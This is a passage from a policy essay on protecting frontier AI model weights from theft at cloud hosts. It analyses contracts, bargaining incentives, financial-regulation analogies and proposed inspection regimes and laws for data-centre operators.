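A bank is one of thousands of customers and has little influence over a hyperscaler's terms. The largest AI developers have much more. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts signed contracts for AI computing at their full stated value. OpenAI accounts for $730.4 billion and Anthropic for $671.5 billion, while the next largest buyer, Microsoft, has $70.9 billion. OpenAI also accounts for all of the roughly $300 billion in contracts counted for Oracle. Actual spending could be lower because the total includes optional amounts, but Oracle still has far more reason to accommodate OpenAI than to accommodate a bank.

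CoreWeave (2025) valued its contracts with OpenAI at up to about $22.4 billion. Its terms for OpenAI are noticeably better than those for Meta on several points that matter for security.

| Subject | Contract with OpenAI | Contract with Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for new features | CoreWeave provides them unless impracticable, at cost plus a margin | CoreWeave may choose to provide them for a fee |
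| Effect of a security breach on confidentiality claims | No express exclusion | Security breaches do not count as confidentiality breaches |
| Suspending the service to protect the host's systems | Not among the host's permitted reasons | At the host's discretion |

Under the OpenAI contract, a request for stricter security counts as a request for a new feature, so OpenAI can buy a measure that goes beyond CoreWeave's normal standards, much as Quillon does in the $40 million example. The two companies must still agree on an order and its price, and if CoreWeave considers the request impracticable, they must meet within ten days to look for an alternative. OpenAI may also test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses, provided it hands over the results. The contract is direct evidence against the third premise, at least for a very large developer.

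Meta is also one of the largest buyers, with $65.2 billion of commitments by AIStockWire's count, so size does not guarantee strong terms. Meta may have cared less about these terms because it has its own data centres, or it may have given them up for a lower price.

An AI developer's bargaining power can also weaken protection from theft. CoreWeave promised OpenAI that it would suspend service only for a few listed reasons, such as a legal order, unpaid bills or a request from OpenAI. Suspected theft is not on the list, so if CoreWeave saw someone copying model weights, it might have to reach OpenAI before disconnecting the machines. The term makes sense for a company that fears outages, but an hour's delay could matter if the thief had a fast connection.

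### Where bargaining can fail

A developer has the most influence over its host before it signs a contract. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses their computers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It can end each agreement if the host doesn't repair a material breach, but a security weakness that breaks no agreed standard wouldn't give it that right. The developer could still raise security when negotiating its next order, and companies growing this fast place new orders often.

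Shorter contracts make it easier for both sides to leave. Either party can end Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, beginning in 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic could leave because of poor security, but SpaceX could drop a customer whose demands were too expensive. When computing is scarce, a host may easily find another buyer while the developer struggles to find enough machines elsewhere. The interviewer in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* cited reports that less new capacity than expected would come online over the next year.

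According to an analyst in the same interview, Anthropic has deliberately spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. That should help it in negotiations, because it can move some work if one host refuses a request. But every extra copy of a model's weights adds to the risk of theft. If Quillon kept its weights with five hosts, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 4.9 per cent. Quillon would also have to negotiate good security with all five.

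Trust is another obstacle. Quillon can test Norvane's network from outside, but it can't easily tell whether Norvane vets its night-shift technicians properly. Suppose Quillon thinks there is only an even chance that Norvane would carry out the $40 million measure as promised. Quillon would then pay at most $30 million, which is less than the $36 million Norvane needs. The bargain would fail even though both companies could gain from it. Reliable inspection, by a regulator or by an auditor both companies trusted, could make the bargain possible.

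Some measures protect several customers at once. Suppose three developers keep models in the same Norvane building, and better firmware checks would be worth $15 million a year to each. The checks cost $40 million, and Norvane would pay $4 million of that to reduce its own expected losses. Together the developers would gain $45 million, more than the remaining $36 million, but each would prefer the other two to pay. They could share the cost, much as German banks share audits of cloud providers, but competitors may find it hard to agree on who benefits most.

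Small developers have most of a bank's disadvantages. A company that spends $5 million a year with a hyperscaler can't expect it to redesign a data centre or accept liability for a loss of several billion dollars. If the company's model is no more capable than many others, the public may lose little if it is stolen. A small company that develops an unusually dangerous model is a harder case, because its influence over the host depends on how much computing it buys, not on how much damage the model could do.

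The third premise is therefore too broad as a claim about split incentives. The largest developers can contract for many of the protections they want for themselves, although poor information, shared benefits and existing commitments will prevent some agreements. The premise is much stronger as a claim about harm to outsiders, because bargaining power gives neither the developer nor its host a financial reason to consider the public's losses.

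### Hosts that own part of the developer

Some hosts share in a developer's losses because they own part of the company. After Anthropic's sale of shares, Amazon would own 14.7 per cent of the company and Google 13.7 per cent, according to projections in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). If a theft reduced Anthropic's value by $3 billion, Amazon's share of the loss would be about $440 million. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by strategic business partners. The lack of votes doesn't weaken a host's incentive to prevent theft, because the host can improve security in its own buildings without controlling the developer's board.

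In the invented example, a 15 per cent stake in Quillon would raise Norvane's average loss from $200 million to $650 million, so the measure would be worth $13 million to Norvane instead of $4 million. Norvane would need a 60 per cent stake before it would pay $40 million without a contribution from Quillon's other owners. The measure's combined value to the two companies and their owners would stay at $64 million, because a stake only shifts part of the loss from one group of shareholders to another.

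Hosts can also be competitors. Amazon sells models that compete with Anthropic's, and Fortune (2026) quoted the analyst Linthicum as saying that Amazon "will view Anthropic as the enemy in many cases". But competition is weak evidence that a host would welcome a theft. A competing host might mind less if the developer lost its lead, but a thief who sold the stolen model cheaply would take business from the host's own models too.

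### Developers that run their own data centres

A company that both develops and hosts AI models has no split incentives between the two businesses, at least if its managers consider the whole company. Google, for example, can host its own models in its own data centres. If Norvane and Quillon merged, the new company would count the full $64 million and take the $40 million measure without negotiation. It would still reject the $100 million measure, because its accounts would not include the public's losses.

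Anthropic plans to set up data centres too, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). This might give it control over guards and staff that it now has to leave to a host, but it may still have to rely on landlords and equipment owners. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June the company had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and that it had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. If a landlord controlled access to the building, the developer would still depend on someone else for part of its security.

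A developer might also choose to spend more than its financial interest requires. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of American company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects. Trustees without a financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of its board. If Quillon had similar rules and decided to count a tenth of the public's losses as its own, the expensive measure would be worth $100 million to it, so it could pay Norvane the $96 million needed. But a competitor that counted only its own losses would avoid that cost and could charge its customers less.

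## What a regime for hosts of frontier AI would need

Direct oversight could make frontier AI models harder to steal from the companies that host them, but copying either financial regime would not be enough. An overseer would have to choose hosts by the models they store, order repairs, fine hosts that disobey and enter data centres in the United States. Most AI laws and bills put duties only on developers. The most promising design would keep those duties and add a power to examine whoever runs the developer's machines.

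### Choosing which hosts to oversee

Both financial regimes designate a supplier because many people would suffer if it stopped working. That test would miss Norvane, the fictional cloud provider, if its only important customer were the AI developer Quillon. A test aimed at theft would cover any host that stores the weights of a model above a set level of capability. A host of any size could qualify, even with only one customer.

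Small hosts matter because their security can be poor. SemiAnalysis' *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security* covers newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips ("neoclouds") and offers a tool that checks their machines for outdated software with known flaws.

A host may not know which model a customer is running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concluded that providers could probably recognise a large training run, and estimate how much computing power it used, from data they already collect. In research the paper cites, software told ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy, though under tidier conditions than those in a working data centre. Checking finer details would require access to the customer's code or data. The developer should therefore have to tell both the regulator and the host when a model crosses the threshold.

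The regulator could first filter models by how much computing was used to train them, then test the abilities of those above a threshold. Computing is easier to measure than ability, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. The threshold should also rise over time, since there is little point in guarding a model if anyone can download one just as good.

Some protections would come too late if the regulator waited until the weights arrived. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building security into a data centre is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years. If Norvane starts designing a cluster in 2027 and Quillon loads a model onto it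 in 2029, the regulator needs to see the plans in 2027. A signed contract to host such a model should therefore be enough for designation.

### Which parts of the financial regimes would transfer

| Part of the regime | In finance | For hosts of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | Financial firms depend on the supplier | The host stores, or has agreed to store, a model above the threshold |
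| Scope | Services to financial firms | Every system through which someone could reach the weights |
| Standing rules | Binding in the UK only | Binding, and specific about the attackers to stop |
| Repairs | Orders in the UK, recommendations in the EU | Orders |
| Inspection | Documents, interviews and visits | The same, plus attempts to steal a dummy model |
| Incident reports | Disruption, or harm to financial firms' data | Any suspected access to the weights |
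| Sanctions | No fines in the UK; in the EU, none for refusing a repair | Fines for disobeying an order, and a ban on receiving new models |
| Fees | Designated providers pay in the EU; undecided in the UK | Hosts and developers share the cost |

The regime would have to cover the systems that hold a frontier model's weights or give access to them. That would include a separate AI cluster that no bank uses, which financial overseers can't easily cover. It would also include the ordinary cloud's login service and maintenance tools if they gave access to that cluster. It would exclude services such as a host's email for schools.

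Even complete control of the host would not protect everything worth stealing. A RAND report on "algorithmic insights", meaning knowledge of how to build better models, points out that they can leak through conversations and visible screens. Protecting these insights is mostly the developer's job.

The standing rules are harder to write. British rules often require "appropriate" measures or "reasonable steps", and a host that worries mainly about criminals could argue that it had met them. Existing certificates would not settle whether its measures were enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* compares widely used standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of data centres that train frontier models, to identify where the standards' assumptions do not hold.

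The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at requirements for level 5, RAND's highest security level. But *Implications of the AI Security Gap* quotes RAND's admission that experts disagree deeply. Some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best ones. A regulator could not fairly fine a host for missing a standard that nobody knew how to meet. It could instead require specific measures, such as a cap on outgoing data, and revise the list as attack tests revealed more.

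In such a test, Norvane could place a two-terabyte file of random numbers on the cluster and guard it as if it were Quillon's model. Hired attackers, some starting with an ordinary engineer's login, would have two months to steal the file. The regulator would learn how far they got, when the alarm went off and whether anyone responded. A successful theft would be strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed attempt would be weaker evidence of safety, because a state can spend years preparing and may use flaws that the testers don't know about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack classified intelligence about real attackers, which the government could use to improve the test.

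Norvane should have to report suspected access to the weights to both the regulator and Quillon within hours, even if no service stops. The law should also let Norvane disconnect the machines while it investigates. Otherwise, a host with a contract like CoreWeave's with OpenAI might hesitate to disconnect them while the weights were being copied.

Fees should be manageable. If the overseer employed 80 specialists at an average cost of $400,000 a year, the annual bill would be $32 million, or $4 million each if eight hosts split it equally. A fee based on the value of each host's AI contracts would be fairer to small hosts.

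### The $40 million and $100 million measures

In the earlier example, a measure at Norvane's data centre would reduce the expected losses of Norvane and Quillon by $64 million a year and the public's by $400 million. If the measure cost $40 million a year, Quillon would pay Norvane to take it. The bargain could still fail if Quillon doubted that Norvane would do the work properly.

A regulator could solve that problem through inspection, even without the power to give orders. The measure is worth $60 million a year to Quillon if Norvane carries it out, and Norvane needs at least $36 million to do so. Quillon will pay $36 million once it is more than 60 per cent confident that Norvane will carry out the measure. If an inspector's report raised that confidence to 90 per cent, Quillon would pay up to $54 million. The regulator would have to share the result of the inspection with Quillon.

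If the measure costs $100 million a year, the two companies together lose $36 million by taking it, however well they trust each other. They would probably reject a recommendation of the kind the EU's overseers make. Norvane could explain that the cost exceeded the benefit to its customer, and Quillon would agree. Publishing the refusal might embarrass them, but it would also expose the security gap to thieves.

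An order would leave the companies $36 million a year worse off and everyone together $364 million better off. That calculation depends on the public's loss from a theft, which the regulator can estimate only roughly. The regulator should therefore have to publish its general method and let hosts appeal, as providers can appeal some decisions under DORA.

The order must also be backed by a penalty. If Quillon contributed nothing, Norvane would save $96 million a year by disobeying, or about $263,000 a day. The EU caps its daily penalty at 1 per cent of average daily turnover, which would easily exceed Norvane's daily saving for a provider earning $100 billion a year. For a host earning $1 billion, the cap would be about $27,000 a day, or $5 million over the six months for which the EU can impose the penalty. A small host with a dangerous model could find it cheaper to pay that than to do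 the work. An AI regime should allow penalties at least as large as the savings from disobedience, and continue them until the host complies.

### What finance has and AI lacks

Financial regulators had decades of experience supervising banks before they took on the banks' suppliers. The nearest American equivalent to these regulators for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed requirement for checks on new models would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. There are also few important hosts, so a specialist public team is realistic, though it would have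 to compete with the hosts for security engineers.

Financial regulators also license the financial firms that use cloud providers, and European supervisors can, as a last resort, order those firms to stop using a provider. No American statute licenses AI developers in this way. If one did, the regulator could require licensed developers to store their weights only with hosts that pass inspection. Heim and colleagues suggest two other measures: requiring hosts to hold a charter to operate, as deposit-taking banks must, and requiring a licence to buy AI chips.

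A last-resort order might be easier to use in AI than in finance. Ordering hundreds of banks off a cloud provider would stop payments. If the weights at risk belong to an unreleased model, the regulator could have Quillon encrypt them and withdraw the key without interrupting anyone's service. Quillon would lose weeks of work, which is serious, but the harm would fall mainly on the two companies. For a model that hospitals and banks already use, the regulator would face much the same problem as in finance, and a ban on sending new models to Norvane would be a more credible threat.

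Third, a regime for AI hosts would lack a large group of customers whose records show which hosts they depend on. The EU needs registers from about 22,000 financial entities to work out which suppliers matter, whereas an AI regulator could ask five developers where they keep every copy of their models. If each used five hosts, the list would cover 25 hosting relationships.

### Who could inspect American hosts

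The United States has examined banks' suppliers for much longer than Europe has. Under the Bank Service Company Act, which dates from 1962, a federal banking agency can regulate and examine work that an outside company does for a bank as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify the agency within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first. Because the agency's power applies to the work itself, it does not have to designate the supplier first.

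It applies to cloud providers too. *Fed Examined Amazon's Cloud in New Scrutiny for Tech Giants* (The Wall Street Journal, 2019) described a visit by examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond to an Amazon facility in Virginia. Amazon let them read documents on its laptops but not take any away. The visit shows that American officials can enter buildings that European inspectors can enter only with consent. It also shows that a legal right to examine a hyperscaler does not guarantee a relaxed relationship with it.

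The Act gives banking agencies no authority over Amazon's work for Anthropic, because an AI developer is not a bank. Congress could write a similar clause for AI. The agency that examines Quillon could then examine Norvane's work for Quillon as if Quillon did that work itself, and Quillon would have to report each new host within 30 days. The clause would work only if an agency already had the power to examine Quillon.

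*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as the government does at major banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models to check protection against theft. But if "facilities" meant only buildings that the developer controls, they might not be able to enter a rented data centre.

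European authorities could do less about weights held in Virginia. They could make good security a condition of selling the model in Europe, but they would have to rely on American inspectors or on evidence from the companies to verify it. If the US government did nothing, oversight by other countries would mainly protect the copies held in those countries.

### Putting the duty on developers

A developer that owed a strict duty to protect its weights would have to buy good hosting. If the law required the $100 million measure wherever Quillon kept its model, Quillon would pay Norvane the $96 million it needs or find another host. In principle, such a duty deals with harm to outsiders without regulating Norvane. It is the most serious challenge to the claim that direct oversight of hosts would be better than the alternatives.

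Lawmakers have mostly chosen a mild form of this approach. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

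California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but lets each choose its own standard. Theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, so the silent copying of Quillon's model would not qualify at first. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also puts its duties on developers. Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can examine Norvane only if Quillon's contract provides for it.

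The EU asks for more in its AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure", wherever the machines are. Signatories to the accompanying code of practice commit to setting a security goal and reporting a theft of weights within five days of learning about it. The European Commission's AI Office can fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office has no similar power over a company that only hosts the model, so a developer such as Quillon must bargain with a host such as Norvane for the evidence it needs, including notice of any theft it would have to report.

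Three federal bills would go further than the state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that all of them would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Their treatment of developers differs:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval could come with conditions on hosting, but a thief may take the weights before release.
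- The SAFE AI Act would set binding safety standards and put government evaluators inside AI companies, who would test models even before internal use. Most measures would start only after 18 months.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which based duties on the size of the developer and included independent audits.

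SAFE is the best place for a clause on hosts, because it would already put evaluators inside developers. The bill's duties fall on "frontier labs", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Amazon or Google might be covered as a developer of its own models, but a company that only rents out machines would not be. SAFE would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders. A thief who deliberately uses a stolen model to attack a hospital is a different case, so this liability might do little to pay for the $100 million measure.

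The White House accord of September 2026 relies on voluntary promises. Hashim and colleagues report that frontier developers have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) lists six participating companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Google and SpaceX also host Anthropic's models, but Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave are not on the list. If Norvane let the auditor in, an audit could help Quillon trust Norvane enough to agree on the $40 million measure, but it would not make either company pay for the $100 million one.

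Duties on developers work best when the developer is large, can see what its host is doing, and expects a penalty about as large as the harm it might cause. Small developers lack bargaining power over their hosts, and even OpenAI can't vet CoreWeave's technicians itself. Hosts may also be taking on a larger role. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still keep model weights on their own hardware and laptops, but will probably confine them to data centres. These weaknesses are good reasons to add a power to examine hosts while keeping the developer's duty.

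### General cybersecurity law

The EU's NIS2 directive already covers cloud providers and data-centre companies. Authorities can inspect the larger ones, order them to fix failings and impose fines. For these larger companies, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The implementing rules for cloud providers treat a loss of confidentiality caused by a suspected attack as a significant incident, even without an outage, so Norvane would probably have to send an early warning about the theft within 24 hours of learning of it.

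NIS2 is also broader than DORA. Authorities judge whether a company's security is proportionate partly by an incident's possible effects on society and the economy, so they could count the harm to the hospital attacked with a stolen model. They could in principle order the $100 million measure. But they must also consider cost, and the directive sets no standard for protecting AI models from states. An authority that supervises thousands of companies might never examine an AI cluster closely. A specialist team and detailed rules for frontier models could make NIS2 a serious alternative to a new regime for hosts in Europe, though not for weights held in the United States.

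The UK already regulates cloud providers under earlier cybersecurity rules. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, extended those rules to data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the data centre only for itself. The bill also let ministers give directions for national security. Those powers are better suited to dealing with the theft of AI models than the financial rules are, but again only for machines in the UK.

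The table compares these approaches for a host that develops no models of its own.

| Approach | Who carries the main duty | Can officials inspect the host? | Could it secure the $100 million measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Developer | No | Unlikely |
| EU AI Act and code | Developer | No | Indirectly, if the AI Office demanded it |
| NIS2 and UK cyber law | Host | Yes, within their territory | Possibly, by order |
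| White House accord | Participating companies | No | No |
| MONITOR and SAFE | Developer | Not clearly | Indirectly, through approval or standards |
| FRONTIER | Developer | Not clearly | Unlikely |
| Developer's duty plus a clause on hosts | Both | Yes, in the United States | Yes, with a power to give orders |

### Using hosts to oversee developers

Heim and colleagues proposed a wider role for hosts, which would secure their customers' models, keep records of who used large amounts of computing, check whether customers' reports were true, and cut off those who broke the rules. They considered current security almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers, and suggested stricter standards for hosts able to train frontier models. Their American example was President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

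Securing a model is a separate job from policing its developer. Record keeping would help a regulator find hosts and investigate a theft. But Norvane could have a conflict of interest if asked to judge whether Quillon has broken the law, because it may sell competing models or may not want to lose a large customer. A regime against theft could adopt the security and record-keeping duties without the other duties.

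Later work has strengthened the case for security standards more than the case for policing. IAPS argues that private firms will probably underinvest in security because they don't bear all the harm a breach does to society. A RAND review of security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care found that the regimes' founders had also concluded that market forces were not enough. Their conclusion is weaker evidence than a measured fall in thefts would be.

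Better hardware might reduce the need to trust hosts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes hardware that would itself protect model weights, giving attackers far fewer ways in. If Quillon could keep its weights unreadable to anyone in Norvane's building, even while the model ran, it would need to trust Norvane's staff much less. Someone would still have to check that the hardware was genuine and had not been tampered with. An overseer could require such hardware once it worked well, which would make some inspections unnecessary.

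### Whether developers would leave, spies would benefit or blame would blur

If the rules covered only companies that host for others, a developer might move to its own data centre to avoid them. Norvane and Quillon could escape a joint loss of $36 million a year this way, so the move would pay if it cost less than that. The public would still bear most of the loss from a theft, whoever owned the data centre. The remedy is to regulate whoever runs the machines. Heim and colleagues would not exempt computing that a company provides to itself, and the British bill included large private data centres.

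Moving abroad is harder to prevent. IAPS expects energy shortages and permit delays to push many AI data centres outside the West, where they would be especially vulnerable. A US law could require US-based developers to keep their most capable models only where US inspectors could visit. Such a law would limit where those developers could build, and it would not bind foreign developers.

Inspection files could also help spies, since a single agency would hold a list of weaknesses at every important host. Suppose five hosts each have a 2 per cent yearly chance of having a model stolen, and inspections reduce it to 1 per cent. The expected number of thefts falls from 0.10 to 0.05 a year. If a stolen file led to a theft at all five hosts, a 1 per cent yearly chance of the file being stolen would add back 0.05 thefts a year and cancel the benefit. Governments have lost sensitive files before.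 In 2015 American officials disclosed that hackers had taken records on about 21.5 million people from the government's background-check systems.

The danger is much smaller if no single file covers every host. If each stolen file exposed only one host, it would take five expected thefts in a hundred years, rather than one, to cancel the benefit. Inspectors could also read the most sensitive documents on the host's premises, as the Richmond examiners did at Amazon, and delete technical details once the host had fixed the problem. Inspectors would need vetting as strict as that of the engineers they inspect, because a spy could apply for their jobs too.

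The remaining objection is that sharing duties makes it harder to assign blame. After a theft, Norvane could say that Quillon had chosen weak passwords, and Quillon could say that the inspectors had approved Norvane. Financial regulators avoid some of this by keeping the bank responsible for its own duties even when its supplier is under oversight. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains a related rule for AI, which requires a model provider to decide who inside the company oversees a risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance.

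The same discipline could work between companies. Quillon and Norvane would give the regulator a list naming the one company responsible for each protection. Norvane would be responsible for the maintenance tool and the vetting of its engineers, and Quillon for its encryption keys and staff accounts. Where both can limit outgoing data, each would be responsible for its own part of the network. Passing an inspection would not be a defence. If a thief got in through a Norvane engineer's login and then used a key that a Quillon employee had left unprotected, the regulator could penalise each company for its own failure.
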